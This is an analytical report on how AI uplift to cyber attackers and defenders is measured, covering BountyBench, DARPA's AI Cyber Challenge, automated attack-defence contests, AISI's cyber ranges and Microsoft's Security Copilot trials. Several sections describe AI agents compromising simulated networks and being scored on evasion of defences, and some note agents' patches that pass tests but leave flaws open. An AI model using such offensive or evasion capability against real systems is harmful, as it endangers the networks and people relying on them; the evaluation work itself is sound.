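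BountyBench gives dollar figures for detecting and patching but not for exploiting, because the harm from an attack is harder to price, so the figures can't be combined into a net figure for defence minus attack. The paper's total of $69,508 for patches adds up the awards of all eight agents, so it counts a bounty once for each agent that earned it. No single agent's total came near $30,485, the largest award in the set. If the same award applies to finding a flaw and patching it, none of the agents patched the flaw with the largest award, and even those that patched 90% of the flaws by number patched less than a third by value. An award is also only what an organisation paid for a report, which may be far from the value of the damage the report prevented.

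These results describe models from the first half of 2025. The version that Zhang et al. presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, gives wider ranges for the custom agents, 17.5–67.5% on Exploit and 25–60% on Patch. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page still listed only ten agents in July 2026. Detection was the weakest skill in 2025, but Anthropic's results with Sonnet 4.5 suggest it was already improving by that autumn. Anthropic's patching experiment is a partial successor to BountyBench because it tested Claude on patching the same vulnerabilities that CyberGym had tested it on reproducing, though its patch scoring was much less reliable.

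### How many breaches begin this way

Even a benchmark that perfectly measured help to both attackers and defenders would cover only some of the ways attackers get in. Verizon, the US telecoms company, analyses thousands of data breaches each year. Its *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% began with an exploited software flaw. CyberScoop reports that this figure is a share of all known routes by which attackers first got in, across more than 22,000 breaches, and that it rose from 20% the year before. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* puts stolen or misused credentials, such as passwords, at 13%, down from 22%.

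CrowdStrike's *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) uses the remaining 69% to argue that AI tests concentrate on the wrong part of defence. CrowdStrike thinks vulnerability discovery gets so much attention because it is easy to score, since a flaw either exists or doesn't. It would rather test whether models can spot misused accounts, investigate alerts and respond to intruders. The company sells products for that work and holds the kind of customer data it argues good tests need, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The figures still support its main point, because a score for finding software flaws doesn't directly cover attacks in which someone logs in with a stolen password.

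Finding more flaws wouldn't prevent all of the 31% either. According to Infosecurity Magazine, organisations fixed only 26% of the critical vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days. Tenable sells tools for managing vulnerabilities and contributes data to Verizon's study. In these cases someone had already found the flaw, and defenders needed help installing the fix.

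The 31% also caps defenders' possible gain but not attackers'. If defenders had removed every vulnerability before anyone exploited it, breaches with a known entry route would have fallen by at most 31%, and by less if attackers had switched to other routes. If attackers had instead tripled the number of breaches that began with an exploit, the total would have risen by 62%. Defenders could gain more if exploitation became more common, which may already have happened. The breaches in Verizon's study took place between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), before any of the 2026 models were released.

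## What did DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge show about automatic repair?

The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year contest between AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Seven of the 42 teams that entered reached the final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *SoK*, based on the finalists' code and the contest's database. (They are a different team from BountyBench's.) They include members of the winning team and of Kudu Dynamics, which helped run the contest, so they have inside knowledge but aren't neutral.

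In the final, each team's system ran for about 143 hours without human intervention and had a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers sent out 53 challenge projects, copies of real open-source programs in C and Java, such as the network analyser Wireshark. They excluded five projects from the scoring because these had no harness, a small program that feeds inputs to part of the software.

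The other 48 projects contained 63 planted vulnerabilities. Most were new flaws modelled on old ones, so that language models could not have learned the fixes in training. In 16 projects, a flaw could be anywhere in the program, which in Wireshark's case meant 4.9 million lines of code. In the other 32, the system also received a set of recent changes to examine. This narrowed the search only partly. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes the winning team's patching system, points out that a change may simply switch on a feature that exposes an older flaw elsewhere.

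### How the scoring rewarded repair

A system could earn points in four ways.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw, for instance by crashing the program | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes a flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether another tool's warning is valid | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle that links the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

The points for a patch or triggering input fell with time, from full points for an immediate submission to half for a last-minute one. The organisers also cut a system's points on each project according to the share of its submissions that were wrong. The penalty figures that Zhang and colleagues give fit a formula in which a system keeps 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴ of its points, where *r* is the share of its submissions that are right. It loses almost nothing at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50% and 13% at 40%.

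These rules favour defence, unlike those of a capture-the-flag contest. A patch was worth three times as much as the input that proved the flaw, and a system gained nothing by turning a crash into a working attack. The organisers also tested each patch against the triggering inputs from all seven teams, so a patch that blocked only the input its own system had found could fail on a rival's. The semifinal rules had let a patch score only if its system first triggered the flaw itself, which held back systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them.

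The accuracy penalty was mild by the standards of real software projects. A system that submitted one wrong patch for every right one kept 94% of its points, whereas a maintainer who received the same mixture would have to work out which half to reject. Still, the penalty affected the final ranking. Theori, a security firm, lost 16.3 points for wrong submissions and came third, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money. Without the penalty, it would have finished ahead of Trail of Bits, by about 227 points to 220.

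### Reconciling the published results

Andrew Carney, who managed the contest, put the number of planted flaws at 70 in his slides at the awards ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. The organisers later found that there had been 63, according to an editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The number of flaws found and patched stayed the same.

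| | Number | Share of 70 (original) | Share of 63 (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 54 | 77% | 86% |
| Patched | 43 | 61% | 68% |

The corrected percentages are the ones to use, but DARPA's article at one point describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the systems identified. That share would be 80% (43 of 54).

Both counts combine all seven systems, so a flaw counts as patched if any one of them patched it. A single system would have patched fewer. The winner, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, submitted about 31 correct patches, some of which may have fixed flaws that nobody had planted. In the semifinal a year earlier, the entrants found 37% of 59 planted flaws and patched 25%. The improvement by the final was large, but the projects and rules had also changed.

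The systems also found real flaws that the organisers had not known about. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws (6 in C programs and 12 in Java) and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws (10 in C and 15 in Java) and 12 patches. Neither source explains the difference. DARPA published its count when the results were announced, while disclosure to maintainers was still under way, so the most likely reason is that further checking confirmed more of the findings.

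All 11 patches in DARPA's count were for Java programs. The Java flaws look fairly modest. In 14 of the 15 on the later list, an input made the program run out of memory or stack space. An attacker could use such a flaw to crash a service, but usually not to take it over.

### Comparison with simpler tools

To see how hard the challenges were, Zhang and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer on them under ideal conditions. They ran it for up to six hours on each harness that could reach a planted flaw, and repeated this three times. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow a complicated format before the program will process them.

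The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and missed 2 that it found. The 22 extra flaws are the contest's best evidence that AI added something to defenders' older tools. Triggering some of them required a valid PDF or spreadsheet containing the attack. Random changes to an input will almost never produce such a file, but a language model can write one after reading the code. The comparison slightly favors the fuzzer, because it had been pointed at the right harnesses.

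The researchers tested repair with two simple agents, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. MultiRetrieval is a small agent built for security patches, and Claude Code is Anthropic's general coding product. Each agent received an input that triggered the flaw, so it only had to fix the flaw, not find it. With three runs per flaw, MultiRetrieval correctly fixed 31 of the 63 flaws and Claude Code fixed 33. Together they fixed 36 different flaws.

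| | Fixed by a simple agent | Not fixed by a simple agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by a contest system | 27 | 16 |
| Not fixed by a contest system | 9 | 11 |

The 16 flaws in the top right represent an advance over a basic agent. The 9 in the bottom left mostly reflect engineering trouble. Some systems never found the flaw, and others ran short of time. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and on Wireshark it spent most of that building the program. Trail of Bits' system stopped working after the third of the contest's seven phases and Theori's after the fourth, and a bug in another team's submission software left that team with almost no points for patches. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system reliably applying only the basic tools would have finished in the top three. Contest scores depended so much on whether a system kept running that they are a poor guide to how well a team's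 method repairs code.

### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

The most important result for measuring defence is that reviewers judged many patches wrong even though they had passed automated checks. Those checks confirmed that each patched version built, that the input that had triggered the bug no longer did, and that the project's tests still passed. Two reviewers then read every patch that passed, and judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches wrong (37.7%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (45.6%).

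The errors were of several kinds:

- **Treating the symptom.** Faced with a loop that never ended, an agent added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions and left the cause of the loop in place.
- **An incomplete fix.** In PDFBox, a library for PDF files, an agent tightened the settings of an XML reader but left out a critical one.
- **Changed behaviour.** One patch stopped a crash in an image library but made the colours at the edges of pictures wrong.
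- **A new bug.** In systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, an agent deleted a command that released memory, and so created a leak.
- **Missing knowledge of the field.** In Wireshark, patches relied on the length that a network packet claims to have, which an attacker can falsify, where they needed the length that the program had verified.

Some of these errors matter much more to security than others. Wrong colours are a nuisance to users, but the flaw is gone. The incomplete fix is worse than it looks, because the project will record the flaw as closed and people will stop looking at it.

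This is a reason to discount patch scores based only on tests. On BountyBench, Claude Code with the same model passed 87.5% of the patching tasks. If 37.7% of those passing patches were also wrong, the true success rate would be about 55%, close to the 52% (33 of 63) that Claude Code achieved here under human review. The match may be a coincidence, since the two sets of flaws differ, but 87.5% is probably too high.

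Human review of patches is expensive compared with generating them. Validating the 110 patches took two person-weeks, or about 44 minutes of expert time per patch, assuming a 40-hour week. The model calls for both agents cost $341, about $3 per patch. DARPA reports that the contest systems submitted their patches in 45 minutes on average. If a person takes as long to check a patch as a machine takes to write it, maintainers will soon become the bottleneck as machines get faster.

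### How accuracy varied between teams

Patch accuracy varied widely between teams in the contest itself. The table below uses figures from Zhang and colleagues for each team's patches, excluding duplicates. The last two columns are calculated from those figures, with all of a team's spending counted as the cost of its correct patches.

| Team | Final score | Patches | Accuracy | Correct patches | Spending per correct patch |
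|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 37 | 83.8% | 31 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 24 | 79.2% | 19 | $2,100 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 63 | 31.7% | 20 | $1,600 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 60 | 23.3% | 14 | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 | 100% | 11 | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 4 | 75.0% | 3 | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 3 | 33.3% | 1 | $7,800 |

About 99 of the 202 patches were correct. The low rates for Theori and Fuzzing Brain come largely from bursts of bad submissions on one or two projects, so their typical patch was probably better than the table suggests. All 11 of Shellphish's patches were correct, but a system with a true accuracy of 76% would have about a 5% chance of getting the same result. Shellphish ran a fuzzer on each patched program for five minutes before submitting, which may have helped, although Zhang and colleagues also credit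 its strict filtering and the particular flaws it patched.

These rates come from the contest's scoring, not from the two reviewers. The contest could count a patch as correct if it withstood every team's inputs and passed the project's tests, even if it changed the program's behaviour in a way no test covered. Team Atlanta's 83.8% is therefore not directly comparable with the 62.3% of Claude Code's passing patches that the reviewers accepted.

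A defender can sometimes fix a flaw without finding it first. Shadowsocks, a tool for getting round internet censorship, contained five planted flaws that repeated the same mistake in one long function. Three systems patched some of these without triggering them, apparently because they recognised the pattern and corrected every instance. But in PDFBox, four planted flaws went unpatched because no system triggered them.

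### What $152 paid for

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per competition task, and compares this with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney defines the figure more precisely as the cost per success. A success can be an input that triggers a flaw, a patch, a verdict on a warning or a bundle, so $152 is not the average cost of repairing a flaw.

The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, which at an average of $152 per success implies about 2,360 successes. That is far more than the number of flaws, and the total probably includes many duplicate inputs, which the rules did not treat as errors. Before Lacrosse crashed, it alone generated over 1,200 inputs that triggered a single flaw. The same $359,000 comes to about $3,600 for each of the 99 correct patches, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that the systems patched.

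Those larger figures are a little too high, because the money also paid for finding flaws and for work on the real ones. But they leave out the two years the teams spent building their systems and the time a maintainer would need to review the results. The comparison with bug bounties is also rough, because a bounty pays for one distinct flaw and usually not for the fix.

### No attacker and no maintainer

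Nobody in the contest tried to defeat a patch. The teams designed the inputs used to test patches to trigger the original flaw. A real attacker can study a released patch and look for a way round it, which an incomplete fix may leave open. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests could have systems attack each other's patches. In DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, machines did attack and defend against each other, but on software written for the contest.

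The contest also measured only how much the systems helped defenders, though they could help attackers too. An attacker could use the part of Atlantis that finds flaws without the part that repairs them. Together, the seven systems found at least 11 planted flaws and, by the later count, at least 13 real ones that none of them patched. In the contest this only lost teams points, but an attacker with the same systems could start from the crashes those flaws caused. It is unknown how many of the crashes would lead to a useful attack, because the rules gave nobody a reason to find out.

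No maintainer decided whether to accept any of the scored patches. The planted flaws existed only in the organisers' copies of the software, so curl's developers, for example, had nothing to fix. Maintainers also care about things that the scoring ignored, such as whether a patch fits the project's style and whether they will be able to understand it in five years.

### After the contest

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source and offered another $1.4 million in prizes for integrating them into software that critical infrastructure uses. Adoption was slow at first. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined all seven codebases more than half a year later and found them "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had built them for the contest's cloud environment, which the organisers had since shut down. One system, Atlantis, needed more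 than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Four teams had added some way to run their systems locally, but a small project would still have had to limit its spending, because a single run without limits can cost more than $1,000 an hour.

Chin and colleagues, who also include members of Team Atlanta, then adapted the bug-finding parts of Atlantis to run on one machine. This took people who knew the system about eight working days, so the obstacle was neglect more than difficulty. They ran the adapted system on eight open-source projects for up to 24 hours each, with a budget of $50 per project for language models. It found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. This result is a much better guide to practical value than the contest score, because these were real bugs in current software and a small team could afford the budget.

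Their evidence on repair is thinner. A language model wrote a patch for each bug, and the framework checked it automatically, much as Zhang and colleagues had. The researchers reviewed every patch by hand before sending it, so even specialists in automatic repair did not rely on those checks. By publication in March 2026, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs, confirmed one, and not yet responded about the other six. The three fixes show that those bugs were worth fixing, but not that the maintainers used the model's patches.

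Other researchers have turned the contest's Java tasks into a repair benchmark. In *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026), each system receives the program, an input that triggers the flaw, the project's functional tests and the change that introduced the flaw. This separates repair skill from discovery skill and from the crashes that distorted the contest scores. But a benchmark that accepts a patch once the input no longer triggers the flaw and the tests pass will still accept some wrong patches. Evidence from Claude Code and MultiRetrieval suggests that more than a third of accepted patches could be wrong.

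## What do contests in which AI agents both attack and defend measure?

Unlike the AI Cyber Challenge, attack-defence contests include opponents who try to get round a team's patches. Each team receives an identical machine containing flaws, and has to protect its own machine while breaking into the other team's. Teams earn points for intrusion, usually by retrieving flags, and for keeping their own services running, since they could otherwise prevent every intrusion by switching their machines off.

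In contests where AI agents both attack and defend, each side's score depends on the other side's skill. If nobody breaks into a machine, it may have had a good defender or a poor attacker. This makes it hard to compare the two kinds of uplift, even though attackers and defenders work on the same flaws at the same time.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

This difficulty shaped the first fully automated contest of the kind, the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which DARPA (2016) billed as the world's first all-machine hacking tournament. Over 96 rounds, seven systems could replace their own programs with patched versions and attack their rivals' programs. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, describe the scoring, which they designed. For each program in each round,

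score = availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a patched program was slow or failed its functional tests. Security was 2 if no rival successfully attacked the program that round, and 1 otherwise. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals that the system successfully attacked.

A system that did nothing therefore scored 2 for every program that nobody broke, and the contestants broke only 20 of the 82. Patching also took a program offline for a round, during which it scored zero. If we ignore the points for attacking and assume that every patch works perfectly, a system that patched in advance lost 2 points per program. A system that waited for a successful attack before patching lost 3 points (1 in the round of the attack and 2 in the next), but only on the quarter of programs that anyone broke, so it lost about 0.7 points per program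 on average. Waiting was the better strategy in the contest, though on a real network the first break-in may do all the damage.

In *the only winning move*, the security researcher fuzzyll (2016) calculated from DARPA's data that an idle system would have scored about 258,500 points and come third. The winner, Mayhem, scored 270,042, less than 5% more. The idle system's score may be slightly too high, because some attacks that failed on patched programs might have worked on unpatched ones. Mayhem won mainly by not damaging its own services. Slides from ISSISP, a security summer school, rank it first of seven in availability but sixth in both offence and defence.

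The qualifying round had avoided this problem because the organisers tested each patch against their own attacks, and a system that did nothing scored zero. Price and colleagues think that such attacks in the final would have given the finalists more reason to defend and shown their patching ability better.

### Claude against Claude

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran the same format with language models. They played 23 15-minute matches on Hack The Box, a platform for practising hacking. Each of the two teams had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all using Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had the administrator password for its own machine, while the attacking agent had only the other machine's network address. Flags were worth up to 300 points and uptime up to 200.

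One match shows how much timing can matter. Both teams' machines ran a website with the same flaw in how it handled email addresses. Team 1's defender fixed the flaw before Team 2's attacker tried to use it, so the attack failed. Team 1's attacker got into Team 2's machine through the flaw because Team 2's defender had not yet found it.

Across all matches, attackers gained initial access, such as a login or the ability to run commands, in 13 of 46 deployments (28.3%). Whether defenders did better depends on what counts as defence. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the paper's match-by-match results.

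| What counts as successful defence | Deployments (of 46) | Share | Compared with initial access (28.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | Higher (p = 0.0193) |
| Patched, and services stayed fully up | 11 | 23.9% | No significant difference (p = 0.81) |
| Patched, services fully up, and no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% | No significant difference (p = 0.21) |
| Services fully up and no intrusion, patched or not | 18 | 39.1% | Higher (not tested) |
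| No intrusion | 33 | 71.7% | Higher (not tested) |

If attackers and defenders had equal success rates, a gap at least this large would appear in about 2% of such experiments (p = 0.0193). Balassone and colleagues consider the two stricter definitions more realistic, and conclude that AI has no inherent advantage in either role.

The definition of attack matters just as much. Attackers captured a user flag, which proves access to an ordinary account, in 6 deployments, and a root flag, which proves full control, in one. The same matches can therefore be used to argue that defence wins, by comparing 25 patches with one root flag, or that attack wins, by comparing 13 intrusions with 7 complete defences.

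The requirement to have patched something is also odd because the unpatched machines did better. Of the 21 machines that nobody patched, 11 (52%) stayed fully up with no intruder, compared with 7 of the 25 patched machines (28%). Attackers got into 8 of the patched machines and 5 of the unpatched ones. These numbers are too small to show that patching did harm, and machines with easily found flaws will tend to be both patched and broken into. But defenders caused some of the lost uptime themselves. The researchers report that defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

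### How far the result can be trusted

The paper's description of the result as "near-parity" is too strong, because a non-significant difference is not evidence of equality. For the strictest definition, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3.6-percentage-point lead for defence to a 29.7-point lead for attack. A study would need about 150 deployments, more than three times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 13 points at these rates.

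The evidence that agents patched more often than they gained initial access is also a little weaker than the paper suggests. Balassone and colleagues treated the 46 deployments as independent and argue that this was conservative. But both teams in a match worked on the same machine, and in 16 of the 23 matches either both patched something or neither did. Comparing the totals match by match gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.05, depending on the test.

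The larger difficulty is that defending was easier to start than attacking. A defender with the administrator password could read the website's code at once, while an attacker had to work out from outside what the machine was running. This is realistic, since real defenders have that access, but it means the 54% and the 28% reflect the different starting positions more than Claude's relative skill in the two roles. The count of patches is also lenient, because one fix was enough even if other flaws remained, and a fix can pass a check and still be wrong.

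Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, most often because neither team captured a flag or lost any uptime. Only 3 of the 11 wins came from captured flags, and the other 8 went to the team that kept its services running better, much as in 2016. Hack The Box doesn't publish a list of each machine's flaws, and in a few cases where an attacker failed, the researchers couldn't tell whether the defence had worked or the attacker had missed a flaw it could have exploited. People also stepped in at times to redirect the agents, so the matches weren't fully autonomous.

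All the agents ran on one model from May 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. The platform closed the contest in June 2025, so it can't simply be repeated. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches are affiliated with Alias Robotics, which develops the software that ran the agents, and the paper ends with a call for defenders to adopt it. This is a reason for caution about the conclusion, though the match table is detailed enough for readers to check the counts.

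A related benchmark, *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), pitted GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 separately against a model called alias1 in 20-minute matches on 10 machines. These matches can show which model makes the better team, but they are less useful for comparing attack with defence, because a team can win through a strong attacker, a strong defender or a weak opponent.

### Cyber ranges with nobody defending

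Most well-known results on AI attacks come from cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attack and defence) with no active defender. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built one called "The Last Ones", in which a model must complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

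The score of 6 out of 10 measures attack with no opposing defender. AISI describes these networks as small and undefended, with the attacker already inside. It also acknowledges, in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, that models were not penalized for setting off alerts.

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive research and has some defences switched on. Internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and automated endpoint protection blocks suspicious activity on individual machines. The designers did not deliberately include a route in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra still took over the research part of the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never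 succeeded.

These results show that such passive defences are not enough to stop the newest models under test conditions. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that no security team or AI agent responded to the attack, that AISI had turned off an important Windows protection for technical reasons, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, which is a long time for an intruder to go unchallenged. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the results gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

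Some evidence suggests that models are weaker at evasion than at network attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evasion, about the same as Sol's 51%. A range with no defenders tests network attacks but not evasion, so scores on it can rise even when evasion has barely improved.

### Adding an AI defender

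*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers on cyber ranges with and without AI defenders. The attackers succeeded in 41–100% of attempts when there was no defender, depending on the range, and in 0–55% when there were AI defenders. The ranges included eight scenarios from MHBench, a research benchmark, and two commercial simulations, one of a military network and one of a corporate network.

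The effect varied greatly between the two commercial simulations. In the military one, a defender running Claude Opus 4.6 contained the attack within 48 minutes, and the attacker compromised none of the 15 machines. In the corporate one, the attacker still got in, but took three times as long and compromised 45% fewer machines. Every time an attacker successfully moved from one machine to another, it used stolen or reused credentials, as many human intruders do.

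The choice of model seems to have mattered more for attack than for defence. Opus 4.6 attacked far better than the other models on every platform, but a much smaller model, alias2-mini, matched its defensive results on MHBench and the military network. On the corporate network, alias2-mini detected the attacker about ten times faster than Opus 4.6. If this holds more widely, defenders could hold off a frontier attacker with a cheap model running on their own computers. It may not, because two defenders that both stop an attack completely look equally good, and a harder attack might show a difference between them.

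This is the best evidence so far that an AI defender can change the outcome of an AI attack, because it compares ranges with and without the defender. It doesn't yet measure defensive uplift, because the baseline was an undefended network, and most organisations that would buy an AI defender already have security software and perhaps a team. Every run also contained an attack, so the results don't show how many false alarms the defender would raise on a network that isn't under attack.

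Commercial interest is a concern here too. In *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, Alias Robotics promotes its own agents, partly by citing tests in the same commercial simulations. The company also admits to failures. In one corporate simulation, its defending agent changed the passwords and blocked thousands of login attempts, but also made a configuration error.

### Designing a fair paired contest

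A fair contest would give both sides comparable access, time, budgets and success criteria, but these can't always be identical. For example, an attacker given the defender's administrator password would already control the system. Researchers could instead vary each side's access and report how much the result changes, such as by letting the defender edit the code in some runs and only watch the logs in others. AISI plans something similar for the attacker in Zero Energy, with one starting position outside the network and one inside.

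Time is harder to match because defenders usually start first. A company may have months to secure a system before anyone attacks it, or only a few hours after somebody publishes a flaw. Organizers could give the defender a head start of an hour, a day or nothing, and record how long each side took, because a pass or fail result after 15 minutes doesn't distinguish a patch made in the second minute from one made in the fourteenth.

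Researchers should give attackers and defenders the same budget cap and report spending separately for each role. Balassone and colleagues report spending only by team, and it ranged from $1.39 to $11.87 per match, so readers can't check whether attackers and defenders used similar resources.

Researchers should define success for attackers and defenders in advance and make the two definitions equally strict. If the attacker has to reach a particular file, the defender should have to protect that file while keeping the service working. Researchers should also know which flaws the machines contain, so that they don't mistake a failed attack for a good defence. Price and colleagues also recommend checking how a scoring rule treats a team that does nothing, only attacks or only defends. This check would have revealed that the scoring in 2016 rewarded teams for doing nothing.

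Control runs would show how much each agent contributes. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an AI attacker succeeds 70% of the time against an undefended network, 50% against ordinary security tools, and 40% against the same tools with an AI defender added. The AI defender's uplift is then 10 percentage points, not the full 30-point drop from the undefended network. Runs with a defender and no attacker would show how often the defender breaks services on its own. Testing every attacking model against every defending model would also distinguish good defenders from those that faced weak attackers, but the number of matches grows quickly. Five models in each role make 25 pairings, and 20 matches per pairing make 500 matches, compared with the 23 that Balassone and colleagues played.

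## How much do AI assistants help human defenders?

Contests between AI agents leave out the people who do most defensive work. To measure how much a model helps those people, researchers run human uplift trials. They randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, then compare the two groups' results.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. If a company's most motivated analysts adopt an assistant first, they may outperform their colleagues even without it. Random assignment makes a motivated analyst equally likely to be in the group with the assistant or the group without it.

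The control group, which works without the model, should have its usual tools, such as a search engine and its members' own scripts. The tasks need known answers so that researchers can score accuracy as well as speed. A good trial also reports results for novices and experts separately, because a model may help novices a great deal without helping experts.

### How many participants a trial needs

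Suppose 50% of defenders complete a task without a model, and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 60%. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of seeing an effect that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. In the standard formula, those choices become the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. Each group then needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385 people,

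or 770 in all. Microsoft's three trials of security work had 147, 149 and 167 participants. With 75 people in each of two groups, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% only if it reaches about 72%.

Researchers need fewer people if they give each person several tasks. If everyone does four tasks, and each person's results correlate at 0.3 with each other, about 183 people per group are enough. Measuring time or a graded score also reduces the number needed, because a pass or fail result carries little information.

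### Microsoft's trials of Security Copilot

Much of the evidence on human defenders comes from Microsoft, which sells the assistant it tested. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024), participants investigated two staged incidents, a ransomware attack and an email fraud, in Microsoft's Defender security software. Half of them also had Copilot. All participants answered multiple-choice questions about the attacker's scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, then wrote a summary.

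| | Score with Copilot (of 15) | Score without | Gain in accuracy | Time saved at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 professionals | 9.74 | 9.07 | 7% | 23% |
| 149 novices | 9.67 | 7.15 | 35% | 26% |

Novices with Copilot scored higher than professionals without it. Copilot may have made up for their lack of training, or the questions may not have tested much professional skill. Novices with Copilot also beat professionals with Copilot at choosing the right response, by 3.87 points to 2.97 out of 5. Microsoft tested the two groups in separate rounds, so the scores may not be strictly comparable.

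The professionals had only Defender instead of their standard tools, so the trial probably overstates how much Copilot would help in their normal work. They were 26% slower with Copilot on the response task. Edelman and colleagues attribute this to the task being short and Copilot often taking more than 20 seconds to open.

A more serious flaw was that the researchers didn't ask the language model grading the summaries to look for unsupported claims, even though participants could paste in Copilot's own text. The model counted how many of 15 key facts each summary contained, and professionals with Copilot averaged 6.95, against 4.67 for those without it. A summary with all 15 facts and five invented ones would have received full marks for content.

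Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks closely matched what Copilot was built to do. Their study used only two incidents, so adding participants wouldn't have fixed this. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) has the same problem. It compared analysts with and without a product from the security firm Dropzone AI and, according to Dropzone AI, used two alerts.

Microsoft's marketing sheet *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment* calls the results for professionals "astounding". A 7% gain with a p-value of 0.04 doesn't justify the word, though the time savings are more impressive. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, classes Microsoft's work with novices as an unblinded vendor self-evaluation without peer review. Microsoft got similar results from people who manage company accounts and devices.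 *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) reports that they were 35% more accurate and took 30% less time.

The company then looked for an effect in real security operations. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, compared 89 organisations that had adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that hadn't, using records of 95,522 incidents. In the third month, adopters' time to resolve an incident had fallen by 30% relative to the comparison group (p = 0.0487). There was no significant change in the first two months, and Bono and colleagues suggest that organisations needed time to learn the tool. This is plausible, but only one of the three monthly results was significant, and only barely.

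Organisations also chose whether to adopt Copilot, and the researchers point out that one might buy it because its security team had just received a bigger budget, which could speed up the team's work anyway. The study also measured only how quickly analysts closed incidents, not whether they closed them correctly, so an analyst who quickly dismissed a real attack would improve the average.

### Responders, developers and phishing analysts

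*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) studied 18 Google security analysts and 50 real incidents. The analysts wrote incident summaries either from scratch or by editing a draft from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.208).

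Two other analysts then compared the edited drafts with the summaries that Google staff had written at the time of the incidents. They preferred the edited drafts in 77% of comparisons and the originals in 11%. But the originals are a poor control, because busy staff wrote them on the job, while the participants knew they were in a study. The summaries that participants wrote from scratch would have made a fairer comparison.

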